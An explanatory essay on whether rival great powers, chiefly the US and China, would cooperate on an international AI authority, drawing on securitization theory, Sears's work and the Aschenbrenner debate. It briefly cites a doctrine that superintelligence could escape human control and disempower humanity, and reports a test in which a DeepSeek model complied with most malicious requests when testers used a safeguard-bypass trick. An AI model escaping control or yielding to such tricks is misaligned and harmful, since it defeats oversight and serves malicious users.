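# Whether Rival Great Powers Would Cooperate on an International AI Authority

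## What an AI authority would be, and what it means to treat AI as a security matter

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about artificial intelligence (AI) incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Both governments treat AI as decisive for national power. Whether they would go further and accept binding limits or a shared institution is a question for international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. Most of the companies building the most capable AI systems are in these two countries, so a limit that one government refused would bind only the other.

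An *AI authority*, in the broad sense, is any standing international arrangement for AI, from a hotline between two governments to a world body with the sole right to build the most powerful systems.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, offered one much-discussed account of why states might refuse such arrangements. According to the tribute *Nathan Sears*, when he died in 2023 he had just finished a dissertation on why states so often fail to act on dangers to humanity as a whole, and he was planning a paper on AI and great power politics. His explanation for this failure builds on an older theory of how governments come to treat something as a security matter.

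### Securitization

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures beyond normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen school, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998).

Politicians argue about immigration, for example, every year, mostly over visas, wages and housing. Suppose an interior minister declares instead that immigration threatens the survival of the nation. The minister is then the *securitizing actor*, someone with enough standing for the claim to carry weight, and the nation is the *referent object*, the thing that needs protection. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from a beginners' textbook, describes how the actor usually stresses that the threat is grave and urgent, warns of a point of no return, and offers a way out. Parliament and the voters are the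 *audience*. If they reject the claim, the minister has made only a "securitizing move" and immigration stays in ordinary politics. If they accept it, the government can take *extraordinary measures*, such as closing the border, that it could not have justified before.

After the Paris attacks in November 2015, President François Hollande declared France at war with an army of jihadists. He announced border controls and a state of emergency, which gave the security forces controversial powers at home. E-IR counts this as a successful securitization. Hollande's declaration worked somewhat like a promise or a bet, because it changed what people could legitimately do next.

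Scholars in this school accept that the attacks took place. They study how describing the attacks as war made some responses available and pushed others aside. Likewise, a scholar who says that a government has securitized AI is not saying that the danger is imaginary.

Journalists, academics and think tanks supply much of the story about a threat but lack the power to move the issue out of normal politics. E-IR calls them functional actors. Most AI scientists who warn of catastrophe are in this position. They can try to persuade a president, who would still have to persuade everyone else.

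Scholars disagree about what gives a security claim its force. Some say it is the word "security" itself, while others say it is the speaker's position, the audience and the circumstances. The second view suits AI better because a claim about AI has several audiences at once: a legislature, an industry, allied governments, and the rival government, which also hears speeches meant for voters.

An issue can also return to ordinary bargaining and debate, which Wæver's early essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* calls *desecuritization*. Wæver has said that he prefers this to securitization. Emergency politics concentrates power in whoever declares the emergency.

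### From the nation to humanity

The original theory dealt mainly with states and other groups that cast each other as threats. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) restated that this was because such groups easily construct one another as enemies, while it is hard to find an audience for claims of a threat to the whole international system. But they thought the theory had missed something above the level of states, so they added the concept of *macrosecuritization*, which is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state.

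A macrosecuritization can gather many smaller threats under one heading. Romaniuk and Webb apply the idea to the US "war on terror" in *Extraordinary Measures*. In their reading, numerous local and specialized securitizations added up to a single monolithic threat, and targeted killing by drone was one of the extraordinary measures that followed. As this example shows, even a very large security claim can be directed at an enemy, and it need not bring rivals together.

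The case that matters for AI is the one in which the referent object is humanity. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued for a security policy centered on protecting humankind from human-made dangers, with consequences ranging from the collapse of civilization to extinction. He thought existing frameworks dealt badly with such dangers and that the national security framework could make them worse. A government that builds a weapon to protect its nation adds to the weapons that threaten everyone, including its own citizens.

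Applied to AI, this gives two competing security narratives.

| | Humanity securitization | National securitization |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Humanity | The nation |
| Where the danger comes from | The technology | A rival state |
| Which measures follow | Collaboration, mutual restraint, some constraints on sovereignty | Military strength, deterrence, a favorable balance of power |

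US Vice President JD Vance used the national narrative at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, where he warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" who weaponize AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the speech and argues that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security make the case against meaningful regulation nearly irresistible. The narrative predates the current administration. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites a US national commission's warning that America's technological predominance, the backbone of its economic and military power, was under threat. The same paper treats China's 2017 AI development plan as a marked step toward Beijing's goal of becoming a technology superpower.

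Officials have also voiced the humanity narrative. In a September 2023 speech, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI. Bareis and Ackerl use the speech as evidence that the idea of catastrophic AI had reached policy.

Governments and experts mix national securitization with macrosecuritization. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a discourse analysis of twenty-five statements by government agencies, technical bodies and media, found both, in tension with each other. It also distinguished language that names concrete adversaries and legitimizes extraordinary measures from language that speaks of risks and recommends prevention through ordinary regulation. The sample is too small to show which narrative influences governments, but the distinction is useful because someone can regard AI as a danger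 to everyone and still want to handle it by normal political means.

The narratives sometimes recommend the same thing. Writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) points out that survival is the core aim of national security too. A state that ignores a threat to all of humanity therefore fails by its own standard. But a rival's advantage is visible this year, while the shared catastrophe may never come.

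### Which states count as great powers

No world government exists to act on humanity's behalf, so the decision falls largely to the great powers. These are usually defined as states that can project military force across the globe and have the economic resources to sustain it. Stevenson (2019) sets the threshold at the ability to coordinate and deploy military or economic power around the world in multiple domains. The United States clearly qualifies, and most analysts now include China. Russia is usually included because of its nuclear forces, though its economy is far smaller. Some lists also include Britain and France.

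Sears proposed a different test, under which a state is a great power if its national capabilities pose an existential threat to humanity. He assessed eight leading states (China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) against three dangers: nuclear war, climate change and AI. Only China, Russia and the United States qualified. The United Kingdom and France did not, despite their nuclear arsenals, nor did Germany and Japan, despite their large economies.

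The second definition changes who has to take part. If three states hold the means of destruction, those three carry most of the responsibility, and an agreement among them would cover most of the danger. But the definition fits AI imperfectly. Russia is plainly in the group more for its warheads than for its AI, and private companies build the leading AI systems. The group could also grow quickly if dangerous systems became cheap to copy, which has not happened with large nuclear arsenals.

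### Five levels of AI authority

People who ask whether rivals would "cooperate" on AI often have very different arrangements in mind. It helps to separate five levels.

1. **A communication channel.** The US-China agreement of September 2026 belongs here. The White House wording, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, provides for a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and mentions no duty to warn. SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name since 2026 for AI in general. It does not mean AI that exceeds humans.
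2. **A shared assessment.** States study the risks together without promising to do anything about them. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes.
3. **Agreed limits without inspection.** Each side promises restraint and the other takes its word. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets this beside the looser version from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control.
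4. **Inspected limits.** The familiar model is nuclear: inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit civilian plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. An AI version might cap the computing power that goes into training a single system and send inspectors to data centers. Washington and Beijing have nothing of the kind.
5. **Joint or exclusive control of development.** States would hand the most dangerous work to a common body. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946. For AI it could mean one international laboratory with the sole right to train systems above a certain capability.

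Each level requires something that the previous one did not. A channel requires almost nothing, and either side can ignore a call. An assessment requires some openness about what one's own systems can do. A limit requires giving something up, and an inspected limit also requires letting foreigners into facilities that the state regards as strategic. The fifth level requires a government to give up the option of building the technology alone. Success at the lower levels is therefore weak evidence about the higher ones, since two governments can talk about incidents for years while still racing each other to build the technology.

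### The security dilemma

In a *security dilemma*, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950 for this situation, which can arise without an aggressor. Suppose Washington restricts exports of advanced chips and builds larger data centers purely because it fears falling behind. Planners in Beijing see the growing capability but not the motive, so they prepare for its worst use and raise their own spending. Washington then takes that response as proof that it was right to worry. After a few rounds, both states have spent more without becoming safer.

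Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when observers cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI fits that description rather well, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them can also find the same flaws in a rival's.

An AI race also risks accidents, because a rushed system may do harm that no one intended. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a 2022 model that combines the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with features of patent races, in which the winner gains most and the outcome is uncertain. In this model, spending on safety can increase the total risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner, and the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to doubt that better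 safety research alone would make a race safe.

The dilemma is most severe from the third level of authority upward. A state that keeps to an uninspected limit while its rival cheats weakens itself and may find out too late. Channels and joint assessments do not change either side's forces, which is probably why governments accept them first.

### Four positions

Observers draw four conclusions about whether rivals could agree. Sears held that great powers fail to cooperate when national securitization prevails among them and they fear each other more than the technology. Advocates of national primacy argue that the leading state must stay ahead first, because only a secure lead protects it and gives a rival reason to accept limits. Others expect rivals to restrain themselves out of self-interest, even without trust or shared ideals, wherever an unlimited race would leave each side worse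 off than a limit would. Critics of security language think that framing AI as a matter of survival is itself the obstacle. They can draw on Wæver's preference for normal politics and on Bareis and Ackerl's argument that the catastrophic narrative already locks in political choices.

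## The view that cooperation fails when states fear each other more than the technology

Sears argued that great powers fail to protect humanity when they fear one another more than they fear the shared danger. He wanted to explain why they have sometimes agreed that a danger threatened everyone and called for extraordinary action, as they did over the spread of nuclear weapons and over biological weapons, but have not done so over climate change and the loss of biodiversity. He made this argument in his dissertation, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), who introduced a memorial forum on his work in the journal *Global Policy*.

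### Who can act for humanity

Sears concluded that the great powers together decide whether the world acts on a warning, because there is no world government to do so. They hold most of the dangerous capabilities and can block an arrangement they dislike.

Each great power hears the warning about the technology alongside a national narrative about its rivals. Sears argues that agreement becomes possible, though not guaranteed, when the powers come to see the danger mainly as a threat to all humanity, which he calls humanity securitization. If national securitization prevails instead, states put their own power and safety first.

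Sears called the bad outcome *macrosecuritization failure*. It occurs when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the subject warns that something threatens humanity's existence and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states then do too little to reduce or neutralize the danger. Inaction does not count if nobody credible gives a warning or if the warning comes without a remedy, however much harm follows. Sears took a largely positive view of security. He thought that humanity could attain it and that the language of security could give existential risks more urgency in politics.

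Even scholars who agree that the lack of a world authority is the problem disagree about how much authority would solve it, as Lewis-Jones shows in a review of the debate over nuclear weapons. Campbell Craig argues for a world state with a monopoly on war-making weapons. He thinks the great powers would have to accept it before a nuclear war, because they could not do so afterwards. Daniel Deudney thinks strong arms control would be enough, and that states would be much more willing to accept verified mutual reductions than to give decisive military power to a central body. On the five levels of AI authority, Craig's proposal resembles the fifth and Deudney's the fourth.

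### Three conditions

Sears named three conditions that decide which narrative prevails.

Cooperation depends partly on a stable distribution of power. When the ranking of the great powers is settled, a state can accept a limit without much worry about its later position. When one state is gaining on another, the leader suspects that the limit would take away its advantage, and the challenger suspects that the leader wants to freeze the ranking. The theory therefore predicts agreement in settled periods and failure while power is shifting. AI makes stability unusually hard to achieve because governments expect the technology itself to change the ranking, and the more powerful they think it will become, the less stable the ranking seems. Warnings that AI could overpower humanity may also lead a defense ministry to conclude that AI could overpower an enemy first.

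Cooperation also depends on who has the power to persuade each government and what those people want. Armed services, intelligence agencies and weapons makers tend to gain missions and budgets when a government sees a rival as the main danger. Scientists who warn of catastrophe often have little besides their expertise. Cooperation is likely to fail when the people who gain from rivalry have better access to the government. Many physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb campaigned for international control after the war, when they had already lost much of their influence. Even a strong scientific lobby in one country would not be enough, because consensus requires the other great powers to accept the warning too, including any where scientists cannot campaign openly against government policy.

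The remaining condition is what leaders believe about threats. Two presidents with the same arsenal and the same briefings can fear different things. Agreement becomes more likely when the leaders on each side believe the shared danger is real and worse than what the rival would probably do. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared jointly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire only two years earlier, and the military balance had changed little since then, which suggests that a new Soviet leader and the beliefs of both men made a difference. But Lewis-Jones draws a gloomier lesson from the declaration, because both governments acknowledged the danger and still went on relying on nuclear deterrence.

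These conditions can favor different outcomes. A president who is frightened of AI may also face a rising rival and a defense establishment that wants to build faster. The theory gives a clear prediction only when most of the conditions favor the same outcome, and Sears thought that by the early 2020s the growing rivalry between the United States and China was shifting them against cooperation.

### What Sears concluded about AI

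Sears studied three cases at length: AI, atomic energy in the 1940s, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. He followed AI from 2014 to the time of writing and classed it as a failure. According to the tribute *Nathan Sears*, he found that the great powers had not agreed that AI was an existential threat requiring extraordinary action. He put climate change and the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons in the same category. Governments had mostly treated AI as a technology for achieving national supremacy.

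The dissertation's date limits how much can be concluded from this verdict. Sears defended it a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and before the heads of the leading AI companies signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. During most of the period he studied, the warning was about systems that did not exist, and few heads of government had any reason to pay attention to it. Rivalry may have stopped them from acting, but they may also not have believed the warning or not have heard it. The theory can accommodate disbelief under leaders' perceptions, but then disbelief would explain the inaction, rather than fear of the rival.

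When he died, Sears was planning a paper on AI called *Artificial Intelligence and the Tragedy of Great Power Politics*. He adapted the title from a book by John Mearsheimer, who argues that uncertainty about one another's intentions pushes great powers to compete even when none of them wants a war. Narratives matter much less in Mearsheimer's view than in the dissertation.

### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

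In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay urging the United States to treat advanced AI as a matter of national security and to stay ahead of China. A month later, in *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman (2024) used Sears's theory to argue that the essay was dangerous as well as mistaken. If persuasive speech partly determines what is treated as a security threat, a widely read prediction of an AI race can help start that race.

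Futerman began by counting words in *Situational Awareness*, where "national security" occurs 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of seven uses of "existential," he found only one that clearly referred to the risk AI poses to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. Word counts are crude evidence, since "national security" is a stock phrase in any essay addressed to Washington, but they do show where the emphasis lies. Aschenbrenner also said that the scenario that most kept him awake was China or another adversary stealing a crucial AI system.

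Futerman thinks a national narrative does harm by removing options. Once a government believes that its survival depends on supremacy, a moratorium or a single international project looks like surrender, and even ordinary safety rules begin to look like a distraction. The belief can also persist without a real threat. American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor that did not exist, and the wartime atomic project continued after the German bomb program had failed. Futerman therefore doubts the plan to gain a lead first and then use it for safety. A government has to persuade itself that it is in a struggle for survival to build the lead, and it would then have to stop believing this when victory seemed close.

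He also argued that the race is less inevitable than it looks. If AI at or beyond human level is as expensive as Aschenbrenner expected, only a government in emergency mode would pay for it, and a pause would just mean forgoing a large and dangerous expense. This argument is much weaker now, because private companies have continued to build the leading systems without the kind of government project Aschenbrenner described.

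Another of Futerman's arguments holds up better, although it owes little to Sears. Aschenbrenner claimed that AI far beyond human ability could defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Futerman replied that a rival who came to believe this would have a reason to strike before the system was finished. Both sides would then have an interest in leaving the technology unbuilt, and since neither has it yet, neither would have to give up a weapon. He added that war seems to be the default outcome in *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about AI development, although players in a game lose nothing by starting one. The argument works even for leaders who care only about their own countries and don't see themselves as guardians of humanity.

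### Whether experts can change the narrative

Futerman argues that specialists can influence which narrative wins. In his reply to critics on the forum LessWrong, he reduced the case for optimism to two points: national securitization is often the default but not inevitable, and it wins through a struggle between narratives in which expert communities take part. Scientists had some success in presenting the ozone hole as a danger to everyone, and also nuclear winter, the cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war.

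He thought AI safety specialists were better placed than most of their predecessors. They had money and could work on the problem full time, whereas many atomic scientists and climate researchers campaigned alongside their ordinary research. In 2024 people from their circles held senior posts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US military, and at the US government's AI Safety Institute. AI companies had publicly acknowledged that their products might pose an existential risk, so it would be awkward for them to deny the danger as oil companies had done. A halt to frontier AI development would also affect far fewer people than the measures climate change requires.

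This kind of access is fragile because a post in one administration can disappear in the next. Futerman told his critics that he was pessimistic about a second Trump presidency. His examples are also nearly all American or British. Moving the United States toward restraint without persuading Chinese leaders would not produce the consensus that Sears's theory requires.

Sears also had misgivings about whose humanity the experts speak for. *Nathan Sears* quotes reflections from 2020 in which he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences to create a common humanity. A government that hears a rival's scientists speak for all humanity may reasonably wonder whose interests the proposed remedy would serve.

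### Lewis-Jones and common security

Lewis-Jones accepts much of Sears's framework but is less inclined to treat humanity and the nation as competitors. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, he argues that efforts to protect humanity can succeed only if states come to see them as part of their own national interest. To show how closely the two can coincide, he cites a war game of a US-China conflict over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 runs ended in a strategic nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties.

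He proposes *common security*, an idea that goes back to a 1982 international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme. He uses the political theorist Thomas Doyle's distinction between "security against" an adversary and "security with" one. NATO provides its members with security against Russia, and Russia seeks the same against NATO. Under common security, the great powers would treat one another's survival and sovereign status as part of the same arrangement and could keep their leading positions in it. This makes the proposal easier to accept than a world government, because neither Washington nor Beijing would have to take a lower rank.

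Lewis-Jones uses *ontological security*, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, to explain why the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals even if national and human survival largely overlap. Familiar routines, including rivalry, supply this sense. A state that has long defined itself as a nuclear power facing a particular enemy may find the rivalry reassuring, even though it could destroy the state. If he is right, fear of a shared catastrophe will not be enough to end a rivalry, because the rivalry meets a need unrelated to physical safety.

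The explanation is hard to test. Scholars infer a state's psychological needs largely from the behavior those needs are meant to explain, and a government may keep nuclear weapons just because it believes deterrence prevents wars. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines a related problem, using the history of the bomb, of how a technology that threatens everyone's existence comes into use and then becomes locked in. Either explanation would favor early agreement on AI. The nuclear powers have practiced deterrence for decades longer than the United States and China have been AI rivals, so the habit of rivalry over AI may still be weak enough to break.

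Lewis-Jones is not entirely settled on how the change would happen. In a companion paper, *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, he writes that a successful securitization of humanity must find ways to overwhelm the securitization of nuclear deterrence, and he rates the prospects of global nuclear control as marginal while great-power competition is returning. Working within the national narrative is a different strategy from overwhelming it, and seems more promising for AI, since no president or general secretary is likely to give up speaking for the nation.

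### Does the theory explain failure or restate it?

Futerman wrote that if national securitization leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous. A LessWrong reader objected that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman conceded that he had worded the point poorly. He said the definition of macrosecuritization failure already includes failing to deal with the threat, so the dispute is over whether a victory for the national narrative causes that failure. He also called the definition "quite slippery" and said he could imagine cases in which macrosecuritization failed but states still acted effectively.

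The objection applies to Sears as well as Futerman. Great powers control most of the relevant capabilities, so the response will almost always be insufficient when they do not act together, and it is close to a truism that failure follows from a lack of great-power consensus. The further claim, that consensus fails when states fear their rivals more than the technology, is informative only if someone can measure the two fears separately from the result, because inferring from a collapsed negotiation that mutual fear was stronger does not explain the collapse.

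The theory is testable because an observer can check its three conditions before talks begin: whether the balance of power is shifting, who influences the government and what the leaders believe. If these conditions predict the outcome, Sears has an explanation, but it is less clear that his evidence can show that they do. He examined ten attempts at macrosecuritization, three of them in depth. Each condition can be favorable or unfavorable, which makes eight possible combinations and leaves little more than one case for each. The cases also differ in how much states would have to give up and how easily compliance could be checked, and either difference could account for much of the pattern.

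Haydn Belfield, the Cambridge researcher who wrote *Nathan Sears*, raised two awkward examples. Sears counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a case of agreement, but the Soviet Union cheated and built the largest biological weapons program in history, so the great powers' consensus did not make humanity much safer. Belfield also thought Sears should have considered international control of anti-ballistic missiles, on which bitter rivals cooperated. If two governments can limit a technology while each regards the other as its chief enemy, the national narrative does not always prevent restraint.

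That example implies a test for AI. If the United States and China accepted inspected limits on AI while their leaders continued to describe each other as the main danger, that would count heavily against Sears's view. The communication channel they agreed on in September 2026 does not count against it, because the channel places no limits on AI.

### Is framing a cause of rivalry or a symptom?

Futerman's essay gives narrative a large role. To show that governments construct security issues, he imagines a power plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but if a missile from the same place killed five, bombing the launch site would become thinkable. The number of deaths therefore cannot explain what states treat as a security matter. But the example can also be explained without narrative. A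 missile reveals hostile intent and the ability to fire another, and a government would care about both however officials described the attack.

Stephen Clare made this complaint more generally in a comment under the essay, writing that Futerman presented a choice between narratives and left out incentives. Aschenbrenner doubted a treaty mainly because he thought *breakout* would be too easy, meaning that a state could leave or cheat on the agreement and gain a decisive advantage before others could respond. Clare argued that this is a claim about how states would behave under a treaty, and that a critic has to show it is false. He also thought that Aschenbrenner valued American leadership mainly as a means of protecting humanity's future. Another commenter, Charlie Harrison, suggested that military and economic incentives could matter at least as much as rhetoric.

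Futerman admitted that he had overlooked the passage on breakout. He answered that it assumes a particular view of states. Defensive realists, who think states mainly want safety and can be satisfied with enough power, would expect a stable agreement to be more feasible. He also repeated that predictions of an inevitable race tend to be self-fulfilling. As for Aschenbrenner's motives, Futerman thought a race undertaken for humanity's sake would have the same effects as one for the nation's.

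Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was too dismissive of cooperation, but argued that critics of national securitization have to show that it is more dangerous on balance than attempting cooperation, which might collapse, spread the technology or entrench authoritarian rule. Futerman later called the instability of agreements the strongest argument against his own position. He denied that it was a reason to embrace national securitization, since governments could also manage AI through ordinary politics and regulation.

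Other scholars put still more weight on circumstances. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* traces the competing ways of framing AI to institutional, ideological and geopolitical factors, so framing looks at least partly like an effect of deeper conditions. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied nuclear weapons and climate change and blamed a state-centered political structure in which policymakers tend to "eternalize" global threats. Such a structure would hold back the humanity narrative in every great power at once, however skilled its advocates.

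Sears's own theory lies between these views. He argued that the balance of power, domestic interests and leaders' beliefs determine which narrative prevails, and that this narrative then shapes what states do. Narratives probably have the most influence when the facts are uncertain. The missile gap is good evidence for this, because American leaders reacted to a Soviet advantage that better intelligence would have disproved. The same mistake could easily happen with AI, since neither the United States nor China can easily see what the other's laboratories have built. But where one side really could gain a decisive advantage by cheating, changing the narrative would not remove the temptation.

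## The view that the leading state must stay ahead first

Advocates of primacy argue that if a state could win decisive power by cheating on an AI agreement, the United States should get far ahead before it signs one. Some want a permanent lead. Others want a lead big enough that the United States could be cautious without falling behind and could bring China into an agreement on mostly American terms.

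### From an essay to government policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for this view in 2024, in the essay that Futerman attacked. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon ever built and that "the United States must win." He used "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than humans, a narrower meaning than the Trump administration later gave the term.

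In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made American dominance in AI official policy and called for a plan to achieve it. The White House published that plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), in July. It opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who signed the plan, wrote that the AI race was "America's to win." In the press release, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio called winning it "non-negotiable."

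None of these statements describes a lead large enough to start bargaining. The plan offered little even to friendly countries. In expert reactions by Brookie, Herr and colleagues for the Atlantic Council, Trisha Ray judged it "all sticks, few carrots" on international partnerships.

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published *2028*, a version of this view that leaves room for a bargain. The paper contrasts a future in which the United States tightens its controls on chips and leads China by 12 to 24 months with one in which Chinese laboratories trail by only a few months. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best if the United States had a large advantage. The company competes with Chinese laboratories and would profit from the measures it recommends, so its factual claims need checking, but the argument's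 soundness does not depend on who makes it.

### The argument step by step

The case has five premises.

1. Advanced AI may give decisive power to the state that has it first.
2. An authoritarian government would misuse that power.
3. Nobody can rely on a rival's promise not to seek it.
4. A lead gives the leading state time to make the technology safe.
5. A rival will accept limits once it sees that it cannot win.

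Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how a technological lead can be decisive. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems doing research around the clock to compress decades of weapons development into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's did. Even nuclear deterrence might fail if better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

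The Gulf War shows that a gap in weapons can decide a war, but the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them. A state with a lead in AI models would still need factories and armies to turn it into military power. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in a model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics should stop mattering. The premise that a lead in models brings military dominance is most convincing for hacking, where software is the weapon. Anthropic reports that Firefox, using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. A government could use the same ability to break into a rival's networks without having to manufacture anything first.

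The premise also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) identifies this belief as what separates the "dominance doctrine" from the view that such systems would escape human control and destroy or disempower humanity. If the second view is right, a state would gain nothing by building superintelligence first.

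Aschenbrenner imagines a dictator with robot police and soldiers who never mutiny, and AI systems that assess every citizen for disloyalty. Coups and revolts, which have ended many dictatorships, might not end this one. He cites China's mass detention of Uyghurs and its crackdown in Hong Kong, but admits that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He says he trusts democracies because they can correct their mistakes, and he does not claim to know the right values. But he also writes that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it. He relies on courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders to restrain an American president.

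Aschenbrenner distrusts promises because of the risk of breakout, in which one side secretly races ahead to gain a decisive advantage. Arms control in the 1980s could survive some cheating because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash program would not have let either disarm the other. If neither side had any warheads, a few hidden bombs could be decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would be unstable in the same way as total nuclear disarmament. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued similarly in *The Adolescence of Technology* that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democratic ones stopped, since no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists.

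Neither argument depends on China being unusually dishonest. The United States would face the same temptation under such a treaty, and China would have the same reason to doubt American promises.

### What a lead would buy

In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of the essay, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to two years would give a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months would mean a breakneck arms race with "no room at all." He expects the danger to peak during what he calls the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

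He suggests three uses for the extra time. Researchers could spend six months on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The government could redirect its AI systems to defense after someone invents a new weapon of mass destruction. Or officials could take longer to make decisions. A six-month delay would use up a quarter to a half of the longer lead, but it would put a country with the shorter lead at least four months behind.

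Anthropic similarly argues that when competitors are close behind, companies will release models before testing them properly and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to worry about a Chinese lead, but they are weak evidence of how careful an American leader would be under pressure.

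### Would a leader spend its lead on caution?

A state can hold a two-year lead and use none of it for safety. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem for companies, writing in *IV. The Project* that commercial competition could push all of them to race through the intelligence explosion. He proposes a single government-led effort that could decide to slow down, although he is not confident that it would be competent.

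His own illustration shows how hard the decision would be. Officials have ambiguous safety results and are considering a three-month delay to the next training run. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. An official who believes the reports will probably not wait, whether or not they are true. Caution therefore depends on the lead the government thinks it has, and a frightened government will tend to underestimate its lead.

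The government project Aschenbrenner described has not appeared on the scale he predicted. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that his forecasts about computing and energy held up better than those about politics, and that looser export controls ran counter to the security response he expected. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that two American companies dominate the frontier. If either company delays, it risks losing ground mainly to the other, so a national lead of a year would not help a company whose domestic rival is a month behind.

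Some leading developers now want to give up part of the lead for safety. In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He had earlier called even a substantial slowdown fundamentally untenable, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among democracies, and finally seeking a global arrangement. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that the lead over China limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves.

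Trump rejected the idea because he did not want to risk the American lead. This is roughly what *Against Aschenbrenner* predicted a government would do once it had convinced itself it was in a race. Defenders of primacy can reply that in 2026 the lead was still too small to risk. But they have not said who would decide when it was large enough, and a president can always say that it is still too small.

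### What the leader would offer

Aschenbrenner's strategy ends in cooperation once it is clear that the United States will win. At that point, the United States offers China and other adversaries a deal, which they accept because they have no better option. He takes his models from nuclear history. A close alliance of democracies would develop AI together, as Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed at Quebec in 1943 to pool their work on the bomb. Other countries, including authoritarian ones, would get an offer like Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology.

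| The United States and its allies would | China and others would |
|---|---|
| Share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence | Give up their own superintelligence projects |
| Promise not to use it offensively against them | Make safety commitments on the AI they deploy |
| Guarantee not to interfere in their affairs | Accept restrictions on uses with military value |

For China, this would be the fifth level of AI authority, exclusive control, held by the United States. Amodei asks for much less. He wants democratic and authoritarian governments to agree to limit military uses of biology and the ability of AI systems to improve themselves, according to Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026). Such limits could be at the third or fourth level, depending on whether anyone inspected compliance.

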